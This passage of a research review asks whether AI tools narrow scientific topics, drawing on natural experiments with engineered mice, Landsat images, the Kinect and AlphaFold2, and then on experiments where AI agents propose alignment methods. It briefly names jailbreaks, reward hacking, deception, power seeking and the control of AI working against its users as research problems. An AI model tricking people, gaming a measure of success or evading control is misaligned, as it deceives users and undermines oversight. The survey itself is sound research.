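Finally, papers that share only a method may be counted as sharing a topic. If this error produces the gap between AI papers and others, the gap should shrink or disappear when researchers identify a paper's subject without using the wording of its abstract. Some natural experiments allow this because their data include the protein a paper is about or the place a satellite image shows.

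### Mice, satellite images and a games console

Mice with altered genes are standard tools in medical research. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two important techniques for producing them, and its terms limited how academic scientists could use and share the animals. Late in the decade, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements that loosened these terms for academics, but only for some engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked each mouse to a scientific paper, then compared follow-on research on covered and uncovered mice before and after the agreements.

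Follow-on research on the covered mice increased, mainly because scientists pursued more diverse lines of research with them. Murray and colleagues also found that openness brought in new researchers. They found that it did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, although supporters of strong patents argue that inventors will create less if they can't control what they make.

The comparison controls for any lasting difference between the two groups of mice, but the NIH didn't choose which mice to cover at random. It had most reason to negotiate over mice that many scientists wanted, and interest in those mice might have been growing anyway. Growing demand would explain an increase in the amount of research better than an increase in its variety, though more projects are also likely to include some unusual ones.

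The US Landsat satellites have recorded the Earth's surface since 1972, but for years high prices and limits on sharing kept many scientists from using the images. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied what happened when prices fell and the limits were eased. They matched about 24,000 papers that used Landsat images, by more than 34,000 authors, to the almost 3,000 places the papers studied.

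Better access to Landsat images increased the quantity and quality of research using them. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained most. Scientists who began using the images after access improved tended to study neglected regions near their homes and introduce new topics, so the research as a whole covered more places and subjects.

The result for places is hard to attribute to vocabulary, because a paper about a forest in Borneo is about Borneo even if its abstract shares words with a paper about Brazil. However, Nagaraj and colleagues sampled only papers that used Landsat. If an ecologist gave up fieldwork in one region to analyse images of another, the sample would include the new study but not show the loss of fieldwork in the first region.

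The third change was Microsoft's release of the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox games console, in late 2010. Hobbyists quickly worked out how to connect it to ordinary computers, giving researchers a cheap way to track people's movements, which had previously required expensive equipment and specialist skill. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used this unexpected change to study researchers in computer science and electrical engineering.

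Furman and Teodoridis (2020) found that the Kinect, Microsoft's motion-sensing game controller, increased the number of ideas researchers produced and led them to ideas that were more varied and further from their earlier work. The effect was stronger for people who had not previously worked on motion sensing. Microsoft designed the device for gamers, so its release date probably did not depend on what these researchers were planning.

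Of the three studies, this is the one where a change of method is most likely to look like a change of topic. Furman and Teodoridis measured subject matter partly with topic models, programs that sort texts into subjects by the words they share. A robotics researcher who starts using a Kinect will write about depth cameras and body tracking, so her new papers will look further from her earlier ones even if she is still working on the same problem.

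Their main result also concerns individual researchers, so it doesn't show whether the range of the whole field grew. The researchers might all have moved away from their own past work towards the same new subject.

### AlphaFold and the choice of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does in a cell. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, which is cheap to obtain. In July 2021 DeepMind released about 365,000 predicted structures for free, and a year later expanded the collection to more than 200 million.

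Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated the release of predicted protein structures as a natural experiment. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures experimenters had already solved, but a great deal for the rest. They compared the two groups from 2017 to 2024, using 546,646 proteins from SwissProt, a database whose curators link each protein to the important papers about it. Only about 8 percent of the proteins in SwissProt had an experimental structure before the release. Hill and Stein left out papers that reported structures, to measure the effect on other kinds of biology.

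Before the release, solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers as unsolved ones, depending on how one counts papers that cover several proteins. Comparing the number of papers each group gained would be misleading, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates. In one version, papers about unsolved proteins rose 22 percent relative to papers about solved ones (the estimated coefficient was 0.201, and e^0.201 − 1 ≈ 0.22). Across three ways of counting, the relative rise averaged 16 to 25 percent after the release and was 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021.

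This is a moderate widening of research. If each group had accounted for half of all papers, a relative rise of 22 percent would take the unsolved proteins' share from 50 to 55 percent. Papers on what proteins do in the cell increased first. By 2024, papers on disease, gene expression, protein sequences and interactions between proteins had risen by 60 to 100 percent relative to the solved group. Early drug research, measured by the number of laboratory tests of whether potential drugs bind to a protein, showed no clear change, but the estimates are imprecise. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists have to establish what a protein does in a disease before anyone looks for a drug that acts on it.

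The evidence that AlphaFold2 caused the whole shift is less complete. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited the core AlphaFold papers about 50 percent more often than papers about solved proteins did, but only about 2 percent of all protein papers cited them. Even if none of those citing papers would have existed without AlphaFold, they would account for only two or three points of a rise of 35 to 40 percent. Hill and Stein think many users do not cite the system. Another change around 2021, such as SwissProt's curators giving more attention to little-known proteins, could also explain part of the rise.

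A second test uses DeepMind's decision not to predict proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids. Among short unsolved proteins, research grew much faster on those that received a prediction than on those just below the cutoff. The direction of this difference supports the main result, but the estimated increase for 2024 could be anything from 2 to 200 times.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied the same release and found that laboratory experiments had moved in the opposite direction. They counted the experimental structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, for 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. They compared proteins by how well AlphaFold2 had predicted them, measured as the share of a protein's amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70 out of 100.

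| Experimental structures deposited | Change for a fully covered protein, relative to one with no coverage |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| More structures of proteins solved before 2017 | +64% |
| New shapes of a protein (many proteins change shape as they work) | +41% |
| Proteins together with a biologically important molecule | +22% |
| First structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
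| Folds that were new to the archive | −62% |

The percentages describe an extreme comparison, since few proteins have no confident prediction. Between the best-predicted and worst-predicted quarters of proteins, the difference was 14 percent for all structures and 21 percent for additional structures of already solved proteins. By the same calculation, the fall in new folds was about 31 percent rather than 62 percent.

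After AlphaFold2's release, the yearly chance that a laboratory would solve the structure of a previously unsolved protein fell by an estimated 31 percent. However, Mohnen and Gans also found a fall when they repeated the analysis as if the release had come in 2016, so part of the decline predates AlphaFold2. The first structures that laboratories produced were more often of proteins that closely resembled ones they had already solved.

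The two studies can both be right because they count different work. If AlphaFold2 gives a reliable shape for an obscure protein, a structural biologist has less reason to spend a year solving its structure, but a cell biologist has more reason to study it. The result is one fewer novel structure in the archive and one more paper on a neglected protein. The lack of a first experimental structure is therefore weak evidence that scientists are neglecting a protein.

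Mohnen and Gans are concerned instead with the data that future AI systems will learn from. Experimental protein structures are training data for future prediction systems. A laboratory that solves the structure of an unusual protein helps improve those systems but receives little of the benefit, so it has too little reason to choose that protein.

Their comparison of well-predicted with badly predicted proteins can't show how the total number of new folds changed. The same difference would arise if laboratories had shifted their search for new folds to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. A 2026 study by Qian, which Hill and Stein describe, found a similar shift within narrow classes of proteins, with structural biologists turning away from those that AlphaFold2 predicts very well.

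Hill and Stein's results on experiments also make a simple story of narrowing less likely. The number of new experimental structures didn't fall after the release. The most common way to interpret X-ray data starts from the known structure of a similar protein, which made very unusual proteins harder to solve. Researchers can now start from a predicted structure instead. By early 2024, among X-ray structures solved this way with a reported starting model, over half of those with no similar solved protein began from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10 percent of those with a similar solved protein.

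Studies that follow scientists instead of proteins have a selection problem, because scientists who choose to use the tool may already differ from those who don't. Yu (2026), as described by Hill and Stein, found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2, and that this widened the citation gap between the most and least cited researchers. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) reports that researchers who use AlphaFold2 are 9.3 percent more likely to publish on disease, which may partly reflect which researchers adopt it.

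### When data discourages search

New data can also reduce the range of what people try. This is called the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there, not because he dropped them there. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), Hoelzemann, Manso, Nagaraj (who led the Landsat study) and a colleague modeled the effect and tested it in a laboratory experiment and in genetics.

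The effect depends on what the data show. Hoelzemann and colleagues predicted in a 2022 version of their paper that search would suffer when data reveal an attractive option that is not the best. An example with invented numbers shows why. Five laboratories are choosing among five candidate genes to target in a disease. A year's work on the best gene is worth 100 points to a laboratory, the second-best 60, and each of the other three 10. The laboratories know these values but not which gene has which. Everyone sees the results after the first year, and then each laboratory chooses again for a second and final year.

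Without early data, each laboratory picks a gene at random. The chance that at least one picks the best gene in the first year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. All five can then work on it in the second year.

Now suppose early data reveal the gene worth 60. The other four are worth an average of (100 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 32.5 points. A laboratory that stays with the known gene for both years gets 120 points. One that tries an untested gene gets an average of 32.5 in the first year. In the second year it has a 25 percent chance of getting 100 and otherwise returns to the known gene for 60, for an average total of 102.5. Every laboratory therefore stays with the known gene, and none finds the best one.

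The group would do better if one laboratory searched. That laboratory would lose 27.5 points in the first year, but its search would have a 25 percent chance of giving each of the five laboratories 40 extra points in the second, an expected gain of 50 points for the group. No laboratory volunteers, because the searcher would bear the whole loss and get only a fifth of the gain.

If the early data had instead shown a gene worth 10 points, all five would have tried a different gene, since the untested genes would be worth 45 points on average. The table compares the three cases.

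| What the early data reveal | Chance that a laboratory finds the best gene in the first year | Average total points for the five laboratories over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 644 |
| A gene worth 10 | 76% | 710 |
| The gene worth 60 | 0% | 600 |

Data reduces search in this way only when the known option is clearly better than an untested one is likely to be and a better option remains undiscovered. Every laboratory would search if the known gene were worth 30, and there would be nothing better to find if it were worth 100. The group loses more when others can copy a discovery freely, since each laboratory then has more to gain by waiting for someone else to make it.

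The experiment, which Hoelzemann and colleagues ran online in December 2024, supports this account. According to a revised version of *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, revealing the value of an enticing project lowered participants' earnings and led to fewer breakthroughs. The drop occurred because more participants free-rode on others' searches, so the group produced less new data.

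In genetics, Hoelzemann and colleagues asked whether diseases with promising early results go on to produce fewer breakthroughs. A simple comparison could mislead, since some diseases are easier to understand than others. The team therefore used the genes that humans share with laboratory mice. Scientists collect data on these genes first because they are cheaper to study, which has little to do with how important they are in a particular disease. The team found that diseases with early evidence of a promising gene were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early efforts had failed. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

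Hill and Stein describe AlphaFold2 as a "floodlight" instead. A streetlight shows one option among many, while AlphaFold2's release gave scientists some information on nearly every known protein within a year. In the example, laboratories with data on all five genes would all go straight to the best one. The narrowing that Mohnen and Gans found may have occurred partly because AlphaFold2's predictions are much better for some proteins than for others.

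### New data and old data

The natural experiments best support the explanation that research follows data. Scientists moved towards subjects that became cheaper to study, which widened or narrowed the range of work depending on the subjects. Mice, satellite images and protein predictions gave many scientists material they previously could not use, and follow-on work spread across more subjects. But in genetics, early data on a few promising genes discouraged the search for better ones.

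Selection can't easily explain these shifts, because the changes came from outside and the mouse and protein studies compared research materials, not people. It may still explain much of the gap between individual scientists who use AI and those who don't. Confusion between method and topic can't explain changes in which proteins or places scientists study, but it could still affect comparisons of AI papers with other papers, which rely on the wording of abstracts or on topic labels. None of the experiments tests whether search rankings or the growth of fields cause narrowing. A change that reaches a whole field at once is a poor test of growth, because every scientist in the field works among the same number of papers.

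The example of the five laboratories also shows why the kind of tool matters. If the known gene is worth 40 points instead of 60, a laboratory that stays with it for two years gets 80 points, while one that first tries an untested gene gets, on average, 32.5 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 87.5. Searching is the better choice, at least if no other laboratory is doing it. A tool that extracts more from existing data might raise the known gene's value to 60, and laboratories would stop searching. A tool that supplies new data on the untested genes has the opposite effect. If it made work on each of them worth 30 points more, their average would rise to 62.5, and every laboratory would search even if the known gene were worth 60.

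AlphaFold2 gave biologists their first information about the shapes of most proteins, and it also made further experiments on well-known proteins easier. The AI papers that Hao and colleagues studied mostly use methods such as image analysis and statistical summaries, which usually work on existing data. Narrowing is therefore more plausible for them than the studies of mice, Landsat and AlphaFold2 alone would suggest. A direct test would need an outside change that gave only some fields a better way to analyse the data they already had, and none of these natural experiments includes such a change.

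## What carries over to AI alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. For example, they train chatbots not to flatter users and look inside models for signs of deception.

None of the studies discussed here compares the topics of alignment researchers who use AI with the topics of those who don't. The findings come from other fields, and whether they apply to alignment research depends on whether the conditions behind them also hold there.

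### The size and shape of the field

The published maps of the literature mostly cover AI safety, which is broader than alignment and also includes work on the misuse of AI and on catastrophic risks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of this literature, reports that the number of publications has grown since 2016.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is the most detailed of the recent maps, covering 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and a second pass removed those that treated safety as a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers. The number rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent).

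Three of the 19 subfields on the map contain 72 percent of the safety papers. They are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as intended). Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, are mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or the control of AI systems that may be working against their users. Silva tested whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and found that none of the 2,182 abstracts names Black communities. Only 11 percent mention any harm that AI does to people or social groups.

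These shares depend on how finely the labels divide the field. If interpretability were split into three equal subfields, the top three would hold 49 percent of the papers instead of 72 percent. The same map divides AI ethics into 20 subfields, and the top three hold 60 percent of the ethics papers. Safety research therefore looks somewhat more concentrated than ethics research, but the two sets of labels aren't strictly comparable.

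The size of the field also depends on its definition. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 2,874 papers purely about safety and another 609 that mix safety with ethics at 12 conferences, though their data lacked the 2025 papers from two of the largest. Silva attributes the difference to their broader definition, which includes general work on making models robust and explainable. Roytburg and Miller also found that about 83 percent of the co-authorship links in their network join two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. A study of topic range could thus get quite different answers depending on whether it counted safety and ethics as one field.

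Both maps leave out work that appears outside conferences. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not passed peer review and because many later appear at conferences, so the same work could be counted twice. Alignment researchers also publish on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, and on company blogs, but citation databases cover few of these posts. An earlier study, *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022), analysed forum posts as well as papers and described a fast-growing field with several subfields emerging at the same time.

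Leaving out forum posts could make the field appear to narrow when it has not. Suppose alignment researchers work on ten topics, and those working on the three most speculative stop submitting to conferences and post on forums instead. A map of conference papers would show the field shrinking from ten topics to seven, although its range had not changed. If forum authors began submitting to conferences, the same map would show the field broadening.

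### Which comparisons researchers could repeat

Hao and colleagues left out computer science because many of its papers develop AI methods, and alignment research has the same problem. Of the safety papers Silva counted, 97 percent appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences. Hao and colleagues' classifier, trained on AI journals and conferences, would probably flag nearly every alignment paper as using AI. It couldn't distinguish a researcher who used a chatbot to plan an experiment from one who only studied chatbots, and almost no papers would be left for comparison.

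The detector that Kusumegi and colleagues used could avoid this, because it looks for machine-like wording, not for AI as a subject. But they left AI research out of their main analysis because it was growing fast, and alignment research has grown quickly too. A study of alignment research would need a comparison group growing at the same rate.

Knowledge extent would be hard to use here because it depends on a sample's farthest paper, and so on the sample's size. Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 papers from each group at a time. Samples that large would be possible with the 2,182 safety papers only if between 46 and 54 percent of them came from AI users. Comparing by year would be harder still, because the map has only 160 safety papers from 2020 to 2022 and another 160 from 2023.

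Samples could be smaller, but they must be the same size every year. If 1 in 100 safety papers is far from the centre of the field, a sample of 34 papers, the 2020 total, has a 29 percent chance of containing at least one of them. A sample of 1,282 papers, the 2025 total, is almost certain to. The field's extent would appear to have grown between these years even if its mix of topics had stayed the same. The average distance between pairs of papers doesn't increase with sample size, so it would suit a small field better, despite its other faults.

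Comparing careers would also be difficult. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 78 percent of authors have only one paper. Many of them have presumably published on other subjects, so a study of their whole careers would reveal little about alignment research. A study of only their alignment papers would have too few per person to show whether someone's range had changed.

The release of ChatGPT is another poor starting point because it gave alignment researchers a new subject as well as a new tool, while most other fields gained only the tool. Silva found that safety research shifted over these years from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models. Researchers could have changed topics because chatbots helped them to, or because millions of people had started using chatbots. Comparing papers from before and after the release can't separate these explanations.

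The oldest question, whether online access narrowed citations, has no counterpart in alignment research because most of that research came after the move from print to the web. There is no earlier period of library browsing to compare it with.

### Benchmarks, open models and shared tools

The natural experiments suggest that researchers move toward topics where data is available. If so, benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers, could draw alignment researchers toward the topics they cover. Open models, which anyone can download and retrain, and ready-made auditing software may have the same effect, because researchers who have them can start work at once.

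Conference papers fit this pattern. About 94 percent of the safety papers that Silva analysed rely on automated metrics, and about 1 percent include studies of people. Among the ethics papers, 69 percent rely on automated metrics. Research has also grown around particular techniques. One is *preference alignment*, which means training a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. By 2025, more than 20 AI conferences together published more than 200 papers a year on it, according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026).

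Companies concentrate on similar subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts academic and corporate papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The corporate groups published mostly on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and little on policy or on risks that arise after a model's release.

None of this shows that AI tools changed what anyone works on. Machine learning researchers relied on benchmarks long before chatbots could help them, and companies may test models because they sell them. Bekkerman and colleagues found that topics across computer science have become more alike since at least 2015, so a similar trend in alignment research would not by itself suggest that AI tools were the cause.

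Much of the field may also lack the kind of score AI tools need to work on their own. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem whose solutions a computer could grade, and noted that most current alignment research isn't like this. They hope that agents will take over well-defined problems and leave people more time for vaguer ones. In that case, AI might add work on a few topics while human researchers covered the rest. If researchers instead chose problems that agents could work on, the field would cover fewer topics. The maps can't show which is happening because they don't record who used AI.

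A good benchmark result could also discourage researchers from trying something new, as early data on promising genes did in genetics. But where known methods work badly, a benchmark that shows this could encourage them to look for others.

Alignment researchers' work may also become more alike because they ask the same few models for ideas. Tang and Yang's experiment supports this indirectly, because even ideas from different models were more alike than human papers were. How much this matters depends on how often alignment researchers take their topics from a model, which none of the maps measures.

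Rewards for publishing could carry over more easily, since many alignment researchers compete for places at the same conferences as other computer scientists. Those who publish more with AI should benefit too. However, companies wrote 37 percent of the safety and reliability papers counted in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared with 29 percent of all the generative AI papers counted. Citations and paper counts may matter less for company researchers than for academics.

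### Ideas from automated alignment researchers

The closest evidence from alignment research itself comes from experiments in which AI agents did the research. These experiments show how much the agents' ideas varied, but not how using such agents affects the topics human researchers choose.

Wen and colleagues ran teams of nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents tried to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They worked in parallel and shared their results on a forum. One team started without assigned research directions, while each agent in the other team was given a different direction.

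A Claude model sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, and the researchers tracked the variety of ideas over time by calculating the entropy of the families in use. The agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team assigned different directions kept its variety. The researchers tested only one team of each kind, so part of the difference could be chance.

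*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger test with ten problems, including flattery of users, deception and disclosure of private information. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model. They could read one another's results and a shared survey of earlier research. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all runs.

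Most proposals for a given problem used the same kind of training, but the most common kind differed between problems. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98 percent trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Across all ten problems, 56 percent of the methods mainly used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, and 28 percent used preference optimisation. On two problems, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through.

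To track variety over time, Chen and colleagues sorted each problem's methods into seven to ten families and calculated the entropy of each run of 41 consecutive proposals. They divided it by the highest possible value, so a score of 1 means that the agents used every family equally. The average drifted down slightly but stayed near 0.5, which is equivalent to using about three of eight families equally. Most teams settled on one approach partway through, but those working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) kept exploring to the end.

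They also tested whether human ideas would keep the agents' search broad. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. For one problem, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with a harmful request), they compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. The first received no human idea, the second received one idea for all five agents, and the third received a different idea for each agent.

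The teams with five ideas began with more variety, at 1.9 bits of entropy versus 1.5 for teams with one shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, out of a maximum of 3 for eight families. If ten of eleven consecutive proposals belong to one family and the other to a second, the entropy is 0.44 bits, so by then almost every proposal was from the same family.

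This seems to conflict with the result from Wen and colleagues, where different starting directions preserved variety. The later experiment, by Chen and colleagues, is more reliable because it repeated each condition seven times. But the two teams studied different problems and measured different things. Wen and colleagues compared agents with one another at each moment, while Chen and colleagues looked at consecutive proposals. The agents in the later experiment were also explicitly allowed to drop their human idea if something else worked better.

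The experiment's design probably explains part of the convergence. All five agents read the same survey, saw the same leaderboard and tried to raise the same score. Human researchers with one leaderboard might converge as well. The agents also had only about 30 minutes on one processor to train each method, which made reinforcement learning, a slower technique, rare. Chen and colleagues ran some tests without the shared forum or the survey, but they compared the scores, not the variety of ideas.

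They also didn't measure how varied the 30 human ideas were, only how novel. Three Claude models searched earlier research and gave each idea a score from 1 to 100 for how much it differed from that research and how much it would surprise a researcher. For sycophancy, the human ideas scored 36 and the agents' best method 39. For power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42. A group's ideas can all score highly without being varied, for example if five researchers propose the same surprising method.

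Chen and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents could test only ideas that a Claude model rated as surprising enough. The novelty of the best method rose to 64 for sycophancy and 66 for power seeking. Agents can therefore move away from familiar methods when the rules require it, at least according to Claude models. The model that filtered the ideas was also one of the three that scored them, so the scores may be a little too high.

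The best human and agent proposals for deception were nearly the same idea, training a model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure from the user. One pair of ideas can't show whether people's or agents' ideas are more varied, but the experiment's data would allow a direct comparison. The researchers could ask separate agents for one idea each, without a forum or leaderboard, and compare the average distance between those ideas with the average distance between the human ones. The result would still be imprecise, because there are only 30 human ideas spread over seven problems.

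Records of published work could eventually supply a baseline for the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a planned bibliometric study of alignment papers, but the study would measure research practices, such as how papers report uncertainty, rather than topics. The pilot covers only ten papers.

### Findings and conditions

The last column of the table gives the confidence that each finding carries over to alignment research.

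| Finding from other fields | Condition it depends on | Does the condition hold in alignment research? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online access changed which journal articles scientists cited | The field moved from print to online journals | No, most of the research is more recent than the change | Very low |
| Scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations | Researchers can identify AI users and follow their careers | Hardly, since the usual classifier would flag nearly everyone and most authors have one alignment paper | Low |
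| Papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics than others | There are large, equal samples of papers with and without AI | No, the field is small and its papers are nearly all about AI | Low |
| Larger fields replace their central ideas more slowly | Papers are too numerous for readers to follow | Partly, since alignment is small but belongs to the much larger field of machine learning | Low |
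| Scientists move towards topics with ready data | Some topics have much better data or tools than others | Probably, since benchmarks and open models suit some problems better than others | Medium |
| Early data on a promising option discourages the search for a better one | The known option clearly beats what scientists expect from an untested one | Unknown, and likely to differ between problems | Low |
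| Ideas from AI agents are more alike than human papers | Agents share models, reading and goals | Yes in the two experiments, though neither compared the variety of agents' ideas with that of human ideas | Medium for agents' ideas, low for published research |
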